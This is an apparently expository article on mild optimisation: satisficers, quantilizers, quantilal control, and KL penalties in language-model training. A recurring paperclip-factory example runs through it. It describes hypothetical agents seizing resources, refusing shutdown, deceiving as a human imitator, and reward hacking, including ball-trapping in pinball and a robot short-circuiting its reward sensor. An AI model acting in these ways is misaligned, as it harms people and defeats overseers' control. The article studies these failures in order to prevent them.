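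The maximiser still picks E if the capped score gives partial credit for a miss. Suppose each clip up to 100 earns a point, so 99 clips no longer score the same as none. A miss is at least one clip short, so D, which misses 2% of the time, scores at most 99.98 on average. E averages at least 99.99 even if its rare misses produce nothing. The gain from picking E could therefore be as small as 0.01 clips.

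A modest target does not limit an agent to modest measures, because the agent can nearly always make success more certain. It can buy a spare machine, recount the stock, guard the warehouse, or remove people who might interrupt production. According to Arbital, if every plan can be improved by using one more erg of energy (a tiny unit), an agent that always prefers the better plan will use all the energy in the universe. Bounding the utility function does not by itself remove this incentive if the function approaches its limit gradually.

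Only the threshold rule lacks the pressure, so it is the only one of the three that makes the agent a satisficer.

### Which acceptable plan?

Another fault of the threshold is that it does not determine what the agent will do. Apart from ties, a maximiser's choice follows from its scores, but a satisficer's scores only narrow the options to B, C, D and E, so something else has to select one.

The designers could add a tie-breaker for choosing among the acceptable plans. Choosing the highest-scoring one turns the agent back into a maximiser. Choosing the lowest-scoring one gives B here, but it is also a form of extreme search. An agent with billions of plans to compare would look for the one whose expected output is closest to 100, and there is no reason to think that plan would be normal. Choosing at random among the four gives E a quarter of the time.

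The threshold also leaves everything other than clips unconstrained. An agent could run the better schedule, take over the town's water supply, and still make its 105 clips. Nothing in the definition limits a satisficer to the minimum required, though people usually picture one that way. Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, argued this point in March 2015. LessWrong's *Satisficer* index of forum posts lists his "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and two posts from six days later in which he tried to construct something better.

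The forum discussion of *Defining a proper satisficer* focuses on the idea that a satisficer should not effectively resist another agent that is trying to lower its score. A commenter objected that an ordinary satisficer lacks this property. It does little while it is sure of meeting its threshold, but it will use all its resources if an opponent makes the threshold hard to reach.

This can happen without an opponent, because the threshold is modest only relative to what ordinary plans can achieve. Suppose a machine in the factory breaks, and the four ordinary plans each produce a quarter fewer clips. B now gives about 79, C about 86 and D 97.5. E is the only plan left above 100, so the satisficer has to seize factories, although it could have chosen the better schedule before the machine broke.

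The reply in the discussion was that the new definition should avoid this kind of behaviour. People look at what is achievable and how hard it is before they set a threshold, and the aim was to automate that step. Simon's house-seller has some of this flexibility, because the owner compares each offer with the price they have decided on at that time. With an adjustable threshold, the factory agent would settle for 95 clips while the machine is broken. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule for moving the threshold. If the threshold also rises when clips are easy to make, the agent moves back towards maximising.

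### A learning algorithm that satisfices

Computer scientists have had to specify which option a satisficer picks, because a program cannot run on an incomplete definition. Most of their satisficing algorithms address the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown chances of reward. The agent has to divide its trials between learning about the actions and using the best one it has found.

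Risk-sensitive satisficing is one such algorithm. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, define the value of an action as:

value = *n* × (*m* − *S*)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the action, *m* is the average reward it got, and *S* is the aspiration level. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. In their example, one action has an average reward of 0.4 over 7 trials and another has 0.6 over 2 trials. If *S* is 0.7, both averages fall short, so the values are −2.1 and −0.2 and the agent takes the less familiar action. If *S* is 0.3, both are good enough, so the values are 0.7 and 0.6 and the agent takes the more familiar action, even though the other has the better average. The agent therefore explores while its average rewards are below *S* and favors familiar actions once they are above it.

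Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one action has a true reward probability above *S*, the agent eventually settles on such an action permanently. They also analyse regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best action every time. Without advance knowledge of the rewards, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of trials. If *S* is halfway between the reward probabilities of the best and second-best actions, only the best action is good enough, and they derive a finite limit on the algorithm's regret. Setting *S* this way requires some advance knowledge of the rewards, and they acknowledge that their calculation of the limit relies on approximations, which they checked by simulation.

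Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, replace *n* with *ρ*, the action's share of all trials so far. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Adding *S* to every value also leaves it unchanged, and gives:

estimate = (1 − *ρ*) × *S* + *ρ* × *m*

In this form, the agent behaves as if it initially expected every action to yield exactly *S*, and it gives more weight to its observations of an action when that action makes up a larger share of the trials. When the agent stops trying an action, that action's share shrinks and its estimated reward drifts back towards *S*. Suppose *S* is 0.7, and in the first 100 trials the agent takes an action 20 times for an average reward of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.60. If the agent doesn't take the action again, the estimate rises to 0.69 by trial 1,000 without any new evidence. Shinriki and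 colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting" because the agent still keeps all its data.

Pseudo-forgetting has little effect if another action has an average above *S*, because the neglected action's estimate never rises above *S*. If every action falls short of *S*, the neglected ones keep becoming attractive again and the agent never settles on one. In simulations with an unattainable *S*, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting *S* in light of the evidence reduced regret.

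Other satisficing algorithms differ mainly in what they do before they settle on an action. The simplest tries actions at random until one has an average reward above the level. Another, SAT-UCB, favours actions whose rewards are still uncertain. A third, UCL, adds a confidence threshold and can stop exploring once the probability that an action meets the level reaches that threshold. This directly addresses the endless pursuit of certainty, although in the factory a confidence threshold of 0.95 would still admit E along with B, C and D.

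These algorithms are designed to explore efficiently, and they do not address shutdown. A bandit problem has no off-switch, and actions affect only the reward, so no action can make another unavailable. Risk-sensitive satisficing could even be dangerous if applied to the factory after the machine breaks. The ordinary plans would all have negative values, so they would rank below any plan the agent had never tried, which would have a value of 0. E is the plan the agent is least likely to have tried.

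### What a mild agent should do

A threshold captures only part of what people want from a mild agent, and some have tried to describe the rest directly. Arbital, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries on alignment, treats mild optimisation as one of several properties that a safe agent needs together. Another is low impact, which means changing little beyond what the task requires. An agent that minimises its impact as hard as it can may do strange things to remove its last small effects, and it will find any flaw in how its designers measured impact. A mild agent with no concern for impact might find an easy plan that happens to be catastrophic. For the task of painting one car pink, the most promising design Arbital describes is a mild agent with a penalty for impact and a small goal that it can clearly achieve.

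The entry also explains why mildness is hard to maintain. A planning program makes many intermediate choices, and at each one, taking the top-ranked option is about as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficing rule at the top level does not stop the steps below it from maximising, and for the same reason a satisficer may build a maximiser to do its work. Arbital places mild optimisation within the wider open problem of finding an alternative to maximisation that works for agents with limited computing power and that the agent would keep if it could rewrite itself. Ideally, the agent's degree of mildness would also be adjustable.

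A group at the Summer Fellows programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from how the behaviour looks to people. *Desiderata for Normalizers*, a forum post based on work by Pasha Kamyshev, Dan Keys, Johnathan Lee and colleagues, defines a normalizer as an agent whose actions a human observer would still consider sane or normal even though its utility function is flawed. The post lists four main requirements:

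- Sanity at high power: the agent does better as its computing power grows, and does not become unsafe.
- High value: it does not leave huge amounts of utility unrealised.
- Transparency: people can understand its actions, or at least trust that they are sane, preferably even after it modifies itself.
- Noticing confusion: it detects when it is about to do something that people would consider insane, and takes steps to prevent it.

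The last of these includes coping with small errors in the utility function, with moral uncertainty, and with the agent's discovery that its basic picture of the world is wrong. The post does not claim that an agent could meet all the requirements at once, or that doing so would make it a normalizer. An earlier version of *Desiderata for Normalizers* also included a requirement that solutions not seem extreme to humans, which it described as controversial and hard to formalise. It did not require agents to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but said that an agent that violates them should have good reasons.

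The first two requirements are in tension. In one of the post's examples, an agent meant to make trains more efficient has a checking program that accepts only the existing timetable, so it is sane but achieves nothing. A "meliorizer" is at the other extreme. It starts with a default policy and switches when it finds a better one. Faced with a supervolcano, it might find a way to save New York City and stop there, without noticing that it could have saved everyone on Earth. An overzealous meliorizer might instead destroy the Earth, since no one unsaved would then remain on it.

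A threshold satisficer does badly on sanity at high power, because extra computing power may let it find plan E, which also meets the threshold. The post mentions corrigibility as a reason to want transparency, but its requirements don't ensure corrigibility. An agent could meet all of them and still refuse shutdown, if its reasons seemed sane. One of the post's examples of high value is a normalizer that spends years working out how to build the correct utility maximiser and then builds it.

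A commenter questioned whether "normal" is a property of the decision rule. According to the post, a human who wanted paperclips would not try to convert the whole reachable universe into them. The commenter asked why not, if the human really wanted to maximise paperclips, and whether the claim would sound as convincing if it were about flourishing conscious experience. People may seem moderate about paperclips only because they care more about other things. A companion post, *Three Alternatives to Utility Maximizers*, surveys other designs from the same session and sketches their mathematics.

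### The order of search

Simon's own version does select a single plan, because the agent considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If the factory agent considers its plans in the order A, B, C, D, E, it rejects the usual routine, accepts the better schedule and never considers E. If it considers them in reverse order, it accepts E immediately. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the agent's safety depends on which plans it considers first.

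Plans like E rarely occur to a human manager. Suppose the agent draws plans at random from the base distribution, where A has probability 0.60 and E has probability 0.0001, until one passes. Since 40% of draws pass, the chance of ending up with E is 0.0001 / 0.4, or one in 4,000. If all five plans were equally likely to be drawn, the chance would be one in four.

Capable planning software may consider options in something closer to the reverse order. A common way to speed up a search is to examine the most promising options first, and if "promising" means a high expected number of clips, the software will examine E first. A designer who wants the human order therefore has to build it in, by making the agent draw its options from a distribution that people trust.

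Even then, the threshold can undo the protection if the agent may search without limit. After the machine breaks, only E passes, and an agent that keeps drawing until a plan passes will reach E after about 10,000 draws on average. If the designers limit it to 100 draws, the chance that it finds E is about 1%.

The quantilizer avoids this by using a fixed fraction of the trusted distribution instead of a threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. If the factory agent draws from the top 40%, its chance of choosing E is one in 4,000 both before and after the machine breaks. After the break, it will usually choose the better schedule and make about 79 clips.

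## Quantilization: drawing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, defined the quantilizer in a 2015 paper. Like Simon's agent, it settles for a good plan instead of the best one. But its designers limit how far it may depart from a distribution of plans they trust, rather than setting a score that the plan has to reach. This lets them calculate a limit on its expected harm without knowing which plans are harmful.

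### The algorithm

The designers supply a base distribution, a proxy utility and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks all the plans by expected proxy utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps plans until their base probabilities add up to *q*.
3. It picks one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the factory example, plans E (seizing factories), D (buying up wire) and C (overtime) have base probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.09, which add up to exactly 0.1. At *q* = 0.1 the agent therefore chooses only among these three, picking overtime 90% of the time, buying up wire 9.9% of the time, and seizing factories 0.1% of the time. If a plan falls across the cut-off, only part of its base probability counts. At *q* = 0.2, only 0.1 of the better schedule's 0.3 counts, so the agent picks that plan half the time.

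The fraction is measured by probability, so the number of plans doesn't matter. An agent with a billion bizarre plans available is still unlikely to choose one if the trusted distribution gives them a tiny total probability. In one of MIRI's examples, a system that has to reduce cancer could do so by making some other fatal illness more common. People who work on cancer almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour is unlikely to do it either, even if the plan scores very well.

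At *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over all plans with nonzero base probability.

### The limit on harm

Write *B(a)* for the base probability of plan *a*, and *Q(a)* for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The kept plans have a total base probability of *q*, so their probabilities have to grow by a factor of 1/*q* to add up to 1. A plan at the cut-off grows by less, and the dropped plans fall to 0. So for every plan:

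*Q(a)* ≤ *B(a)* / *q*

Now let *h(a)* be the harm that plan *a* does, which can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all plans gives:

Σ *Q(a)* × *h(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *B(a)* × *h(a)*

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times the base harm on average, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designers could define harm as how much worse a plan is than doing nothing, judged by what they actually want, counting any plan that is no worse as 0. They don't have to calculate the harm of any particular plan, but they need good reason to believe that the average harm under the base distribution is low.

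For the factory, where only E is harmful and does 1,000 units of harm, the results are:

| *q* | Chance of choosing E | Chance of at least 100 clips | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 0.502 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.00025 | 0.955 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.971 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.9999 | 1,000 |

The harm reaches the limit in every row because the harmful plan also has the highest score. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first step, from imitation to *q* = 0.4, which nearly doubles the chance of success and adds 0.15 units of expected harm. Lowering *q* further to 0.1 adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success and another 0.75 units of expected harm. At *q* = 0.0001 the agent always picks E, the harmful plan. A harder task might need a much smaller *q* than this one.

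### Why no other rule does better

Removing the randomness and having the agent always choose overtime could cause more expected harm than a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, even though overtime seems tame. Overtime has a base probability of only 0.09, so always choosing it makes it 11 times as likely. If overtime were the one harmful plan, expected harm would be 11 times the base harm, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 10 times.

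The proof that quantilizers are optimal generalises this. Suppose the designers want a rule whose expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base harm, whatever the harm function is. The probability of any plan *a* can't exceed *B(a)*/*q*, since otherwise the rule would break the limit if that plan did all the harm. Within this cap, the rule gets the most proxy utility by giving the best plan as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the total is 1. At *q* = 0.1 this means 0.001 for E, 0.099 for D and 0.9 for C, which are the probabilities the quantilizer assigns.

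The theorem therefore implies that if designers know only the base average of harm, no other rule obtains more expected proxy utility under the same worst-case limit. But they may know more. LessWrong's *Quantilization* index of forum posts lists a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution. In the factory example this would work well, because dropping the top 0.01% removes E. But if the harm could be anywhere, dropping the highest-scoring plans gives up proxy utility and makes every remaining plan slightly more likely. Cutting off the top makes sense when designers have reason to think the proxy becomes less reliable as scores rise.

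Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same argument counts against maximising a weighted sum of task reward and similarity to human demonstrations, as many systems do. If such a system settles on a single action from a continuous range, such as one exact angle for a joint, that action has a base probability of zero. Its hidden harm could therefore be arbitrarily large without changing the average harm under the base distribution.

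### A thousand decisions

Suppose the factory agent makes 1,000 separate decisions, each from the same five plans, and quantilizes each one at *q* = 0.1. Its chance of picking E at least once is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, compared with 9.5% for a person drawing from the base distribution. The limit on average harm still holds because the harm from separate decisions adds up, giving an average total of 1,000 units for the agent and 100 for the person.

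The bound on harm fails if the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose an agent plays two games, in each of which it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If the agent quantilizes each game at *q* = 1/8, both of its numbers are always at least 0.875. Under the base distribution, both numbers are that high only one time in 64. If only such pairs are harmful, the agent does 64 times the base harm, although quantilizing each game makes any given choice at most 8 times as likely.

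In a more extreme case, an agent buys or sells one share every minute. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The base distribution gives buying and selling a probability of 0.5 each, so neither choice can become more than twice as likely as it is under that distribution. Yet a million choices could encode a dangerous AI. An agent that quantilized each minute's choice separately would be very unlikely to produce one, but the limit on single choices doesn't rule it out.

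The obvious remedy is to treat all the decisions as one long plan and quantilize once. At *q* = 1/2, the trading agent could then at most double the chance of the dangerous sequence, which starts at one in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. In the pair of number games, an agent with *q* = 1/8 would draw from all the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and would do 8 times the base harm. Its average score would be about 1.67, compared with about 1.88 for the agent that quantilizes each game separately.

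Quantilizing over whole plans doesn't help the factory, though. Any run of 1,000 decisions that includes E makes at least a million clips, so these runs rank above all the others. Their total base probability is 9.5%, so they nearly fill the top 10%, and an agent that quantilizes whole runs at *q* = 0.1 picks one of them about 95% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it gives little protection because it only limits the risk to ten times the base risk of 9.5%.

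Designers also can't easily get the protection of quantilizing whole plans by quantilizing each step. To keep every sequence of 1,000 choices within ten times its base probability, they would have to set *q* to about 0.998 at each step. The agent would then discard the worst 0.2% of what the human might do at each step and otherwise behave like the human. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly.

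### Quantilal control

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for longer tasks, called quantilal control. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and each state gives a reward. Kosoy assumes that hidden harm has the same form, so each state also has a penalty that the agent can't observe, and the penalties add up over time. The designers supply a reference policy, such as the way a human runs the factory, instead of a distribution over plans.

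A quantilal policy does as well as possible against the worst arrangement of penalties that is consistent with the reference policy's record. This amounts to maximising:

expected reward − *η* × max over states of (time the agent spends there / time the reference policy spends there)

*η* is the highest average penalty that the designers think the reference policy incurs, with later times counting for less. The agent's penalty depends on the state it overuses most, since in the worst case all the penalty is there. If the human runs the machines above their rated speed 1% of the time, a policy that does so 5% of the time loses 5*η*, unless it overuses another state by a larger factor. The penalty for visiting a state that the human never visits would be infinite, so the agent avoids it.

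An agent that has to travel between states can't visit them in whatever proportions it likes, so a quantilal policy can't simply rank the states and keep the best fraction of the human's time. But with the usual discounting of the future, the policy needs to consider only the current state, as an optimal policy does, though it generally has to choose its actions partly at random. A computer can also find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing over many steps need not be fundamentally harder than optimising over them.

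Kosoy's result requires the designers to know how actions lead from one state to another. It also protects against harmful combinations only if the state records them. For the trading agent, this would require a separate state for every possible record of purchases and sales.

### Hidden benefits

The base distribution may do well because of benefits that the proxy leaves out, and a quantilizer can lose these benefits. In a variant of the factory example, the usual routine keeps a local supplier in business, which adds 15 points that the proxy doesn't count, and overtime injures workers, which subtracts 100. If we ignore E, a manager who draws from the base distribution gains 0.6 × 15 = 9 points on average from the routine and loses 0.09 × 100 = 9 from overtime, so the manager's record looks harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never uses the routine and chooses overtime 90% of the time,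 so it loses 90 points on average.

The theorem still holds, because the base harm was really 9 and the agent does ten times as much. But designers who looked only at the manager's overall results would have estimated the harm at 0. If ordinary actions have large effects in both directions that cancel out, a distribution can look safe but be a bad one to quantilize.

Carey works out when this matters. He splits an action's true value into the explicit reward *U*, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. He assumes that human demonstrations lose at most *k* on average from the implicit part. A teacher may leave things out of the reward function, in other words, so long as the demonstrations cover them. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden effects of an action can be:

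| Hidden effects of an action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|
| At most *c* better, with no limit on how bad | Quantilizer | average *U* of the quantilizer − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| At most *c* worse, with no limit on how good | Maximiser or imitator | the higher of (maximum *U* − *c*) and (average *U* of demonstrations − *k*) |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | average *U* of demonstrations − *k* |

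Taylor's original setting is the first row with *c* = 0, where actions can have hidden costs but no hidden benefits, and designers could use the formula to choose *q*. Suppose ten units of harm are as bad as failing to make 100 clips, so that the factory's base harm of 0.1 gives *k* = 0.01. The guaranteed result is highest at *q* = 0.4, where it is 0.93. It is 0.49 for imitation, 0.87 at *q* = 0.1 and slightly below 0 at *q* = 0.01. When hidden benefits are possible, the last term becomes important. At *q* = 0.1, it takes 9 points off the guarantee for each point of possible hidden benefit.

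In the second row, a fraction strictly between 0 and 1 is never the best choice. The agent may as well maximise if nothing can go very wrong, and should copy the demonstrations if they are better than maximising. In the third row, every rule except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly, because it lowers the probability of some action that may have enormous hidden benefits and raises the probability of another that may have enormous hidden costs.

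An agent that acts freely in the world is closest to the third row, since its actions can have large effects long afterwards. A narrow task may be closer to the first row. Quantilization is worth using there only if a result somewhat better than the human's is enough, the human's usual way of working has no large unnoticed benefits that the agent would lose, and the proxy improves enough near the top of the human range to justify doing more than imitating the human.

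### Choosing the fraction

Even where the theorem applies, the designers may choose a bad fraction, and Armstrong has described the main ways this can happen. If *q* is too high, the agent draws from too many mediocre plans. In the factory, an agent with *q* = 0.9 would follow the usual routine more than half the time and miss the target about 46% of the time. If *q* is too low, only harmful plans are left. If every plan with a high proxy score is harmful, no fraction gives a good result, which mostly means that the designers have chosen a terrible proxy. They can't look up which situation they are in, because they don't have the harm column.

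Armstrong also considered an agent that keeps every plan whose score is within a certain percentage of the best. This agent is less likely to choose a mediocre plan, but more likely to be left with only harmful ones. If the factory agent scores plans by their expected number of clips and keeps those within 10% of the best, it keeps only E. If it scores them by the chance of making at least 100 clips, it keeps B, C, D and E, and drawing from these in proportion to base probability gives the same result as *q* = 0.4.

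So the design works better with a capped score, and Armstrong suggested setting up the task with this in mind. The designers could ask for a single paperclip and leave some steel, a way of melting it and a pair of robot arms nearby. People could then see that at least one safe plan would almost certainly succeed. If so, there are probably many similar safe plans, and a random draw from the high-scoring plans has a good chance of picking one of them.

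### Experiments with human demonstrations

To test quantilization in practice, Carey changed the rewards in three standard test environments so that each had a misleading proxy. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy is how far to the right it is at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy is how far it leans forward on average. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

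Carey played 901 rounds of Mountain Car himself, collected 3,835 Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer, and took 380 recorded pinball games from an existing dataset. To make a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations, and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the proxy.

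The maximisers got high proxy rewards and low true scores in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximisers every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions were not. In the other two environments, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more than its results support. The paper's description of the method also gives fractions from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results include 0.1 and 0.01.

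The results don't follow the theory closely. Of the three tasks, only pinball has a guarantee, because its hidden penalty can never turn into a benefit, but quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey notes that the theorems describe an exact quantilizer, whereas his networks learned approximate ones from a limited sample. The top 1% is 38 demonstrations in Hopper and about four games in pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. In Hopper, forward lean also correlated with good performance in the human data, so the top demonstrations were better to copy.

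### Experiments with corrupted rewards

An agent with the right reward function can also receive a faulty reward signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. A maximiser would stay in the shower. They show that even an agent that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward can make the same mistake, because it may still settle on the one place where the readings are wrong.

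Everitt and colleagues' quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, lists the states with an observed reward of at least *δ*, picks one at random and stays there. Because it uses a threshold instead of the fraction that Taylor's agent uses, it resembles a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable options. In the factory example, such a satisficer would choose E a quarter of the time. The quantilizer does better in Everitt and colleagues' setting because they assume that good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

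Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that at most *m* of the *n* states are corrupted, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. With the best threshold, the agent's long-run loss per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards is at most:

1 − (1 − √(*m*/*n*))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupted, the threshold is about 0.97 and the loss is at most about 0.06, whereas the maximising agents can lose nearly everything. With a higher threshold, the uncorrupted states on the list have higher rewards, but there are fewer of them, so corrupted states make up a larger share.

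Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. Between one and four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles gave 0.1, and one corrupted tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The average true rewards were:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
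| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupted tile. The quantilizers observed about as much reward as Q-learning but usually obtained far more true reward. Their results varied widely between runs, as expected of agents that choose a tile once and then stay on it.

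All three thresholds let in the same tiles, the goals and the corrupted one, so the threshold should make no difference. The average should be about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The measured values for two and four are close to these predictions, but with one goal tile two of the three quantilizers fall far below 0.45, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why.

The softmax agent also chooses at random, favouring options that look better, but it chooses among actions rather than states. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupted state and only one leads to a good state, a random choice of action nearly always leads to the corrupted one. The quantilizer draws from a list on which each state appears once, so it has an even chance of choosing the good state. Choosing at random among high-reward policies can fail for the same reason, if most of them collect their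 reward in the same corrupted state. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a more general agent that samples policies according to how many different states their rewards come from. They call it impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

They also speculate about a well-known case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. This earned only about 20% more points than winning did. A quantilizer that gave up those points could choose from many winning strategies.

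### Where a trusted distribution comes from

All these results take the base distribution as given. For a grid it can be uniform, but a uniform distribution over everything a capable agent could do would be mostly nonsense and might include many disasters. Taylor suggested learning the distribution from human behaviour.

A very good predictor might leave a quantilizer nothing to choose from. If it can predict a person's next action with near certainty, its distribution contains practically only that action, and so does the top tenth. A possible answer is that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, not because they considered it and decided it was bad. Designers could vary the ideas that a simulated person starts with to get a range of plans the person might well have chosen.

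In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers using a language model, which is already a distribution over what people write. Designers could prompt it to continue a text in which a good person describes how they would do the task. To approximate a quantilizer, they could then sample many such plans and keep one of the best.

Jermyn doubts this would achieve much. The model might simulate a person who believes they are good but isn't. Asking for an unusually capable person makes the plans more useful, but also raises the chance of getting, say, a brilliant biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. With more samples, the agent can find plans from more capable and less probable authors, eventually perhaps including a deceptive AI imitating a human biologist. He thinks a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model roughly to the extent that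 it is more powerful.

Quantilization also takes a lot of computing power, because an agent has to draw about 100 samples to find a plan in the top 1%. This narrows down the options no more than the answers to seven yes-or-no questions would. Jermyn suspects that the computing power would be better used on a larger model with more training.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, not safer than the generative model, in cases where the training data is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. The commenter worried less about the trade-off between power and safety than about the possibility that the data is unsafe. That priority seems right, since the limit on harm is a multiple of the base harm, and no choice of *q* can make up for a large base harm.

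### Training a quantilizer

If *q* is not too small, the agent can draw samples from the base distribution and evaluate them. For a very small *q* this takes too long, so the designers would want an agent that searches for a good plan directly. Ordinary training doesn't produce such an agent, because the designers can't score it on a harm function they don't know.

One proposal is to train two systems against each other. The first chooses actions. The second searches for a harm function that is low on average for the base distribution but high for the first system's actions. In another version, the second bets on whether an action came from the first system or from the base distribution. The first system learns to get a high proxy score without making it easy for the second to find such a function or win its bets.

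To make this practical, the second system has to be restricted to harm functions that it can compute quickly and learn from examples. The original theorem covers every possible harm function, but this version covers only those the second system can find. An agent much better at finding plans than the second system is at finding harms could exceed the limit on harm without anyone noticing. LessWrong's index describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

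## KL penalties and best-of-N sampling in language models

Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical, but language-model developers routinely limit how far a model can move from a trusted starting point. They either subtract a penalty for moving away from the reward during training, or sample several outputs and keep the best one. Both methods need a base model, which has learned to imitate text, and a proxy utility. The proxy usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer.

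### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the base model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, training makes that output more common. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model departs from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described this as the practice for all cutting-edge language models at the time.

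The penalty is based on KL divergence. Write *B(a)* for the probability that the base model produces output *a*, and *P(a)* for the trained model's probability. Then:

KL(*P*, *B*) = Σ *P(a)* × log(*P(a)* / *B(a)*)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically, and infinite if the trained model can produce something the base model never would. Training tries to maximise:

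Σ *P(a)* × *U(a)* − *β* × KL(*P*, *B*)

*U* is the proxy utility and *β* is the penalty weight, the number of points of proxy utility that one nat of departure costs. The solution is:

*P\*(a)* = *B(a)* × exp(*U(a)* / *β*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of *B(a)* × exp(*U(a)* / *β*) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it to get *U(a)* = *β* log *Z* + *β* log(*P\*(a)* / *B(a)*), and put this into the quantity that training maximises. It becomes:

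*β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*P*, *P\**)

The first term doesn't depend on *P*. The second is never positive and is 0 only when *P* equals *P\**, so *P\** maximises their sum.

Each extra *β* points of score therefore make an output 2.72 times as likely relative to the others, so an extra 10*β* points make it about 22,000 times as likely. A quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than 1/*q*, but under a KL penalty the multiplier depends on the scores and has no fixed limit. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this reweighting exponential tilting and points out that it can amplify errors in the reward.

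### The penalty in the factory

Suppose the factory agent's score is its expected number of clips. Plan E, seizing factories, has a base probability of 0.0001 and a score of a million, while the other plans score between 90 and 130. The formula gives:

| Penalty weight *β*, in clips | Probability of E | Chance of at least 100 clips | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.99998 | 0.9999 | 1,000 |
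| 100,000 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 688 |
| 120,000 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 294 |
| 200,000 | 0.015 | 0.51 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

E's probability is one half when *β* is about 108,600. Well below that value, the agent almost always chooses E. Well above it, the agent stays close to the base distribution, so it makes 100 clips only about half the time, as a human manager would. The designers want the agent to adopt the better schedule, but no value of *β* achieves this. The better schedule makes only 15 more clips than the usual routine, so *β* would have to be around 15 for the difference to matter, and at that value E gets all the probability.

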